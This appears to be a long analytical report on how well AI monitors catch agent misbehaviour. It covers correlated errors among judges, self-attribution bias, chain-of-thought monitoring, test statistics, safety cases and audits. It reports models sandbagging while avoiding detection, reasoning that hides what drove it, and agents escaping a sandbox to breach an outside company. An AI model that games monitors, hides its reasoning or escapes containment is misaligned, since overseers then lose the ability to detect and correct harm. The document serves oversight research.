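*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to *ρ*. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy do so on 91%, they are halfway between chance and complete overlap, so their similarity is 0.5. For two equally accurate monitors that give yes-or-no answers, this basic version is identical to *ρ*. Goel and colleagues refined it to count different wrong answers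 as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, today's best models would share more of their errors than the models in the study did.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong on a question, good models will all be marked wrong, and such questions will make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in a widely used test, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of these, all 37 gave the same answer, which could reflect either a shared misconception or a mistake in the key.

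Newer results are still consistent with substantially correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had leading models judge which of two answers was better. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for different Gemini models. In this test, judges from different companies were therefore no more independent than different Gemini models.

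A common formula estimates that *n* judges are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges if every pair's errors have the same correlation *ρ*. At a correlation of 0.4, a panel of any size is worth at most 2.5 independent judges. Published estimates are similar, at 1.88 independent judges for the six leading judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and about 2.2 for the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

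Even using a different type of model as the monitor may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of these decision models. Disagreement among the people who supplied the correct scores may account for some of the overlap.

These judges assessed written answers, so a correlation of 0.4 is a reasonable guess for monitors of AI agents, not a measured value. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) studied monitors that approve payments, which is closer to an agent's work, but its twelve monitors were small models.

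### When a model judges its own work

A monitor can also share errors with the agent it watches. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judging model gave less accurate models too much credit because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had given the same one. This inflation was particularly large for models from the judge's own company or family.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when they asked nine AI judges to mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. The study doesn't establish that similarity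 caused the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without changing its abilities.

Detection rates from staged tests are harder to interpret when the monitor and the agent run on the same model. An agent's own mistakes are often in cases that its model handles poorly, so a monitor running on that model may be worse at catching them than at catching harmful actions that researchers wrote for a test.

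In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model judges an action more leniently when it has just taken the action itself. They asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of code changes and other agent actions, either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the model had produced the action.

In one coding test, a model rating its own work in a fresh conversation scored a working change above a faulty one 99% of the time. The rate fell to 89% when the model rated the change in the same reply that produced it, and to 92% when it rated the change later in the same conversation. In another test, judging within the same conversation made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but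 0 after leaking them itself.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. It was much weaker when another model or a person had produced the action, so a developer who tests a monitor only on prepared examples could miss it.

Showing the action to the monitor in a fresh conversation is an easy way to avoid most of this problem. Auto mode probably does this already, since its monitor doesn't see the agent's explanations.

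Simply telling a model that it had written something produced little bias in this study, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which tested ten newer models, reports that such labels do affect judgements. Not every study finds that models favour their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, checked whether leading models judged models from their own family more leniently and found no strong pattern. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they really are better, which makes bias harder to identify, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains.

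### Failures that a different model wouldn't fix

Some shared failures come from the setup around the models. Two monitors that read the same log will both miss any action the log leaves out. If the log omits 2% of harmful actions and each monitor misses about 3% of the rest, each misses about 5% in total. Even if their other errors are independent, about 2.1% of harmful actions will get past both monitors, nearly the same as if each monitor missed 5% and their errors had a correlation of 0.4. Replacing one monitor with a better model wouldn't get the figure below 2%.

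Copilot's audit log had a gap of this kind when its entries didn't name the files that Copilot had opened.

Monitors may also follow the same rules or read the same unclear request. If a user writes "clean up old branches", a second monitor has to interpret the same four words.

If the agent and its monitor run on the same supplier's models, a single bad update or outage can affect both. An outage is fairly harmless if it stops both, but not if the agent keeps working without its monitor.

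Companies also train their models on overlapping text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this, along with similar fine-tuning and architectures, as a reason why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors when forecasting 568 events. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, but these overstate how much the models shared mistakes. The paper measured each error as the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so two models that always forecast 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

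Similar safety training can have the same effect. A company with two monitors from different suppliers could lose both during an attack if the monitors refused to process the attackers' commands, as commercial models did when Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion.

Text that misleads one monitor may also mislead another.

### What an agent's written reasoning adds

An agent's chain of thought can help distinguish actions that look the same. For example, an agent that does a poor job on purpose may leave the same record of actions as one that isn't good enough. Chain of thought helped METR make this kind of distinction when it looked for the motive behind the July break-in.

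A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is using evidence that the agent itself produced. If the agent wrongly believes that a user authorised a deletion, its reasoning will present the deletion as authorised, and the monitor may accept this.

An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced it, because a model doesn't have to write down every step of its computation. The reason it writes may not be the one that changed its answer. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called monitoring written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

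OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that its newest model's reasoning reveals less than before. In OpenAI's main tests, Astra performed a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated. Depending on the test, Sol could read only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and answers, or everything. The score reflected both missed cases and false alarms.

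Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that read everything also did worse overall, while those that read only the actions did better. In one test, however, Astra scored better simply because it was worse at hiding what it had done, so some of the gain on actions is not reassuring.

The decline occurred mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When both models wrote at length, the gap mostly closed, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, a change OpenAI made shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in Astra's reasoning looked unrelated to the change.

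Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra solves half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was under four minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its estimate. It didn't test whether Astra can evade a monitor.

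OpenAI also tested how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. This worries OpenAI because a model that can control how its reasoning looks might also be able to control what it reveals.

In one test, OpenAI told the models Sol and Astra to deliberately do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's wrong answers but less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor read everything and caught almost none from either model.

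### How worrying is the Astra result?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need a lot of written reasoning should remain easier to monitor. Severe harm is also more visible in an agent's actions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor that read everything caught every successful attack.

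OpenAI also says that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often that misbehaviour is detected. If Astra's misbehaviour is harder to spot, it could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI later added to the system card that readers should consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting the absence of observed failures.

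The tests don't show whether another company's model would have read Astra's reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A different monitor couldn't recover evidence that Astra never wrote, but it might interpret ambiguous wording better. Outside organisations may see even less of the reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute used Astra through the customer interface, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

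If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects that it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is studying alternatives, including directly examining a model's internal activity. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about its influence on other companies. They fear that its reported design, which repeats some of the model's internal computation, will encourage those companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants an industry-wide standard because other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

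### Reasons to expect different mistakes

The strongest evidence for AI monitors is that checking work can be easier than doing it. When Khullar and colleagues showed a model its own code changes in a fresh conversation, it could nearly always tell the faulty ones from the working ones. Writing faulty code didn't stop the model from recognising it as faulty later.

This advantage probably varies with the task. Code either works or it doesn't, and a reviewer can look for the error without inventing a solution. On Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, a judge that got the answer wrong itself had no such advantage. Deciding whether a user authorised an action may be closer to those questions, since the monitor has to interpret the same request as the agent. None of these studies measured whether checking is easier for that kind of judgement.

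The evidence for using models from different makers is weaker. Mixing makers should reduce a model's leniency towards its own actions, but reviewing those actions in a fresh conversation already does much of that. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found more benefit in combining models of different ability. Adding five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to six leading ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.88 independent judges to 3.83 on one test, and from 1.96 to 3.11 on another. But the panel with the most independent evidence didn't always give the most accurate majority vote, perhaps because the weaker models made more mistakes of their own. If a company stops an agent whenever any monitor raises an alert, such mistakes would lead to more false alarms.

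A monitor can also use information that the agent doesn't have. If an agent enters a receipt in yen as if the amount were in dollars, a monitor that reads only the agent's steps may find nothing wrong. A monitor that also checks the company card's bank statement would find that the amounts differ. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could see Astra's actions detected sabotage much better than those that could see only its reasoning. This result shows that more information improves detection, but it doesn't show that two monitors with different information make independent errors. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* reviewed published designs and found that they rarely give monitors different sources, and that most let every monitor read the agent's whole trajectory.

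## What would make monitoring adequate assurance?

If a company runs two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful sessions, 9 harmful sessions a year get past both if the monitors' errors are independent, and 78 if the errors have a correlation of 0.4. The second monitor is useful in both cases, but a company that has promised its insurer that no more than 20 harmful sessions a year will get through needs to know which figure is right. Nobody appears to have measured that correlation for monitors of office agents.

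A monitor is useful if it catches some harm that would otherwise get through and imposes a tolerable burden. To provide assurance, it must also come with evidence that the harm it misses stays below a stated level.

### What an assurance claim has to state

An assurance claim names a harm, an acceptable rate, the conditions and the evidence. For the furniture maker whose agent emailed a supplier its rivals' prices, the claim might be:

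- *Harm:* the agent sends one supplier's prices to another without the user's permission.
- *Acceptable rate:* fewer than 1 in 100 such emails leave the company.
- *Conditions:* the purchasing department's agent, with its present model and tools, and the monitor at its present threshold.
- *Evidence:* tests on cases that the monitor's developers haven't seen, repeated whenever the model or the tools change.

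The rate counts emails that leave the company, so it measures the response as well as the alert. A monitor that flags the email an hour after it was sent would fail.

Most published results fall short of such a claim. Anthropic's finding that auto mode missed 11% of planted dangerous commands includes a harm, a measured rate and the conditions, but somebody still has to decide whether 11% is acceptable. The answer would be different for a leaked price list than for a deleted customer database.

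### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the furniture maker stages 300 leaks and the monitor stops them all. If the monitor misses a share *q* of such leaks, the probability that it stops all 300 is (1 − *q*)<sup>300</sup>. For a miss rate of 1%, that is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%, so a monitor that misses 1% or more would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. In statistical terms, the test puts the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

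As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a miss put the miss rate below about 3/*n*, so it takes about 3,000 tests without a miss to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. With 300 tests, a single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

This works only if the tests are independent. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attempt succeeded against Claude in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the success rate of such attacks is below about 0.4%. But if the ten attempts at each scenario nearly always end the same way, there were effectively only 72 tests, and the upper limit is about 4%.

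By the same reasoning, OpenAI's replay of the July incident is one test. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had earlier given that lead time as "more than a day". Still, one success in one test is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that misses up to 95% of such incidents.

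Developers can also make a good test less reliable by running it too often. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a monitor, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on fresh sets of 300 cases. The chance that at least one version misses nothing is about 63%. The company would have to test that version again on new cases before making any claim about its miss rate.

### Why staged cases may not represent future ones

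The 300 cases also have to resemble the harm that will occur. Ideally they would be a random sample of real harmful sessions. In the running example, where ten of a company's million daily sessions are harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 30 million random sessions to find 300 harmful ones. Searching only the sessions that the monitor flagged would be far quicker, but it would leave out every harmful session the monitor missed.

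Companies therefore stage harmful cases, and the results depend heavily on who stages them. Auto mode missed between 5.7% and 70% of the harmful actions it checked, depending on the test. Testers can stage only what they think of, while future harm may come from a new model that behaves differently or from an attacker who has studied the monitor. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI advises developers to track this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

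Some faults are too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in use, as Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. If an agent does something catastrophic once in 100,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a company running a million sessions a day would have ten such failures a day on average.

A company can usually measure its monitor's false-alarm rate much more precisely than its miss rate, because nearly every real session is harmless. Anthropic tested auto mode for false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls, but had only 52 real dangerous actions to test it for misses.

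### Failure rates too low to test

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, 1993) considers targets such as one failure in a billion hours, which regulators apply to the most critical functions of an airliner. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The paper also shows that, without strong evidence of another kind, a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By that reasoning, a year without a known incident is weak support for expecting ten more years without one.

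Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also ruled out testing each control separately and multiplying the failure rates. If two controls each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. 300 clean tests of each control could then replace 30,000 tests of the pair, but only if the failures are known to be independent. Showing independence at such low rates takes about as much testing as the separate tests were supposed to save. If the failures have a correlation of only 0.1, both controls fail together about once in 900 times.

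Industrial safety systems usually have less extreme targets. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the one that shuts down an overheating boiler, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that has to act no more than once a year, the levels are as follows, with the number of clean tests that would show the weakest permitted performance at 95% confidence:

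| Level | Permitted failures when the system has to act | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 30,000 |

Auto mode's best published miss rates, 5.7% and 7%, would fall within SIL 1, the lowest level, and its other rates would fall short of it. Even this comparison is too favorable to the monitor, because the standard counts failures anywhere in the chain from the sensor to the valve, including an alert that nobody acts on. The standard also requires evidence about how engineers designed and checked the system, because testing alone is not enough, and engineers have no comparable way to inspect the design of a language model.

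For systems that have to act more than once a year, IEC 61508 limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures, and SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. The monitor in the running example misses a harmful session every two days. If each of those sessions could injure someone, its rate of dangerous failures would be about 2,000 times the SIL 1 limit.

A monitor with these miss rates can be well worth having in an office, where a missed alarm might lead to a leaked price list but no injuries. The same rates are a strong argument against making a language model the final safeguard where a missed alarm could result in a town's water being poisoned.

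### Preventing harm before it needs detecting

If detection can't reach a very low miss rate, an organisation can reduce the number of harmful acts that detection has to catch. Several kinds of limit do this:

- *Least privilege* gives the agent only the permissions that its task needs.
- *Isolation* confines its programs and network connections, so that a mistake or a break-in stays in one place.
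- *Short-lived credentials* expire within minutes or hours, so a stolen or forgotten one soon stops working.
- *Approval for irreversible acts* means that a person confirms a payment or a deletion before it happens.
- *Fixed rules* are checks in ordinary software outside the model, such as a ban on emailing unknown addresses. No model can waive them, however persuasive the text it has read.

The purchasing example turns out quite differently with these limits in place:

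| Agent's step | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the invoice | The token opens the clerk's whole mailbox | The token opens this invoice and expires after the task |
| Looks up the order | Any order is open to it | Only this supplier's orders are open |
| Opens rivals' contracts | Allowed | Refused, since checking an invoice doesn't require them |
| Writes a price comparison | Possible | The agent has no rival prices to compare |
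| Emails the supplier | The email goes at once | The email waits for the clerk and can go only to the address on file |

The leak ends at the third step whether the agent followed a planted instruction or just had a bad idea, so no monitor has to work out which. The refusal is also a better warning than most, because an agent that checks invoices has little reason to try opening contracts. If the clerk does want to quote rivals' prices, she has to give the agent access to the contracts for that task, and a monitor is needed again.

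Across the whole company, a monitor with a 5% miss rate misses about 183 of the 3,650 harmful sessions a year. If limits stop 90% of those sessions, 365 remain and the monitor misses about 18. To do as well without limits, the monitor would need a miss rate of 0.5%. Showing that takes about 600 tests without a miss, compared with about 60 for a 5% miss rate.

The real gain could be smaller, because limits tend to stop the obvious cases and leave subtle ones that the monitor may be more likely to miss. If it missed 20% of the remaining harmful sessions, 73 would get through. Alerts would also become less reliable. If one session in a million were harmful instead of ten, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would be right in only about one alert in 10,000. The company could reduce this problem by monitoring only the sessions that still have risky permissions.

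### Overlapping and independent controls

Limits fail too, as they did when agents got back on the internet less than two days after OpenAI repaired its package store. OpenAI concluded in its August report that companies should pursue each security objective with "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". These should cover prevention, detection and damage limitation, and companies should assume that any one control can fail.

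OpenAI's new research environment has two separate layers of network isolation. One surrounds each sandbox, and the other protects the cluster of computers that hosts it. OpenAI also wants to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary, since a control gives no protection if an agent can switch it off. Similarly, if one administrator's login can open both layers, anyone who steals it faces only one control.

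The company also plans to have its own models attack these defences regularly, because systems change all the time and an unrelated repair may break a limit that used to work.

On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet and the automatic stop failed. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since described a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each job shutting itself down.

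OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that the July incident showed why nobody should rely on sandboxing alone.

### Do strict limits defeat the purpose of an agent?

People want agents partly because agents can handle tasks nobody planned for. An agent that can open only one invoice and has to ask before sending any email may save little time, and somebody has to work out new permissions for each new kind of task. Frequent approval requests also stop working as a safeguard once people approve nearly all of them.

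Strict limits also burden developers. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and it accepted in its November post that the new requirements slow releases.

The usual reply is that limits can be stricter for some actions than for others. Much of an agent's work is reading and drafting, which somebody can undo or ignore. Strict limits could then apply only to payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions. If an agent takes 50 steps and only two need approval, the clerk may read both requests before approving them.

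Relying on monitoring instead also costs money. OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

This reply is convincing for an agent with a fixed job, such as checking invoices. It is weaker for a general assistant whose usefulness depends on the "lethal trifecta" of private data, outside text and the ability to send messages. An organisation that wants such an assistant has to accept more risk or give up some of the uses. There seem to be no good measurements of how much useful work different limits prevent.

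### A safety case in steps

Test results and limits provide assurance only when someone explains why they are enough together. This explanation is called a *safety case*, which *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) re-examines what AI developers should take from such industries.

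OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In such a run, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A detailed summary by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, makes it possible to set out the process in steps:

1. *Argue that the model is unlikely to misbehave.* The training team reviews the tasks and the way it scores them, so that the model doesn't earn rewards by cheating.
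2. *Argue that any misbehaviour would stay contained.* The team hardens the sandboxes and the systems around them, attacks them repeatedly to find weaknesses, and keeps records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter.
3. *Argue that monitoring would catch what remains.* The monitors should detect most misbehaviour of known kinds. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
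4. *Have somebody attack the argument.* A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to answer it.
5. *Decide.* The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.
6. *Reopen the decision when the evidence changes.* If a new security weakness might invalidate the argument, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

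After a serious incident, the company is supposed to look for the cause in the training itself, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its findings at the end.

The dissent report is probably the best idea here. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking a team to build an argument for safety invites motivated reasoning. The team that wants to train a model is unlikely to look hardest for reasons to stop. The vetoes could help for the same reason, but all the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI and have to be willing to hold up their own company's most important project. The guidelines are meant to change the incentives by counting safety in performance reviews, and would give auditors enough access to check the argument.

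No acceptable rate seems to have been set. In 卜's account, the guidelines call for a high detection rate and a time limit on alerts but give no figure for either. Without knowing the target, a reviewer can't tell whether 300 clean tests are enough. A monitor that reliably detects known kinds of misbehaviour may also do badly on a new kind, such as the agents' message board when it appeared in May.

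OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because AI keeps gaining new abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a huge improvement on current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count blocked attempts as incidents. That would give reviewers more evidence, since a blocked attempt can reveal a problem before another attempt succeeds.

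The guidelines cover training but not deployment, as The Indian Express notes, so they wouldn't apply to the purchasing clerk's agent. OpenAI's November post describes a separate safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release.

### What NIST has published

No official method for testing an organisation's monitor exists yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied the monitoring of deployed AI and agent identity, but its publications so far mostly describe the problems.

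*Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three practitioner workshops and a review of research. It uses "monitoring" broadly, with six categories that RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Watching an agent for unauthorised acts is therefore only a small part of the subject. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* highlights gaps in standards, infrastructure visibility and data sharing. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, which suggests that many organisations are devising their own.

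Booth and colleagues wrote their February draft on agent identity for a NIST centre that builds working reference designs from commercially available technology. A finished design could show a company how to give each agent its own login, without which nobody can reliably count that agent's harmful acts. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on 10 November about the feedback and NIST's next steps. The project was apparently still at an early stage.

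### What outside checks would test

A company has obvious reasons to believe its own monitor works. An outsider could run a proper forward test, including a random sample of sessions without alerts, and could stage an alert at three in the morning to time the response. Existing checks differ in how close they come to this.

*Embedded evaluators* work inside the company for an extended period. Anthropic committed to them in September and OpenAI promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could do both, because they could see records that never leave the company. How much they learn would depend on their access. METR's agreement with OpenAI, for example, excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. An embedded evaluator under similar terms could learn a great deal about the agents without finding out whether the alarms work.

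Audit laws such as Illinois' SB 315 can make it harder for a company to skip an outside check. But if the auditor checks only that a developer followed its own safety plan, a developer with an undemanding plan could pass with a poor monitor. An audit would reveal much more about monitoring if the auditor also staged misbehaviour and counted how often the monitor missed it.

California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help companies find auditors and help the public trace bad ones, but registering an auditor doesn't test any company's monitor. California also has a transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how the state implements SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond California. Transparency gives outsiders something to compare with a company's conduct, which helps mainly if they can also see that conduct.

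On paper, the White House accord of 29 September comes closest to addressing adequate assurance. Under it, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) commit to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The outside auditor or evaluator is meant to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection operate "as intended". But a monitor intended to catch 80% of harmful acts could meet that standard while missing the other 20%.

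The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish results. A company can choose and pay its own auditor, and the public may hear only that it passed. The accord does say that turning these steps into law may make sense over time. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI asks for mandatory national rules based on what models can do and says it will support state legislation until Congress acts.

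The accord applies to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, so the furniture maker wouldn't be audited under it. Even a perfect audit of its AI supplier wouldn't cover the permissions the furniture maker gives its agent, the files on its shared drive or the people who answer its alerts. The furniture maker could start by staging a few leaks of its own to test its monitoring. Catching all of thirty staged leaks would only suggest a miss rate below about 10%, but a single miss would reveal a problem to fix.
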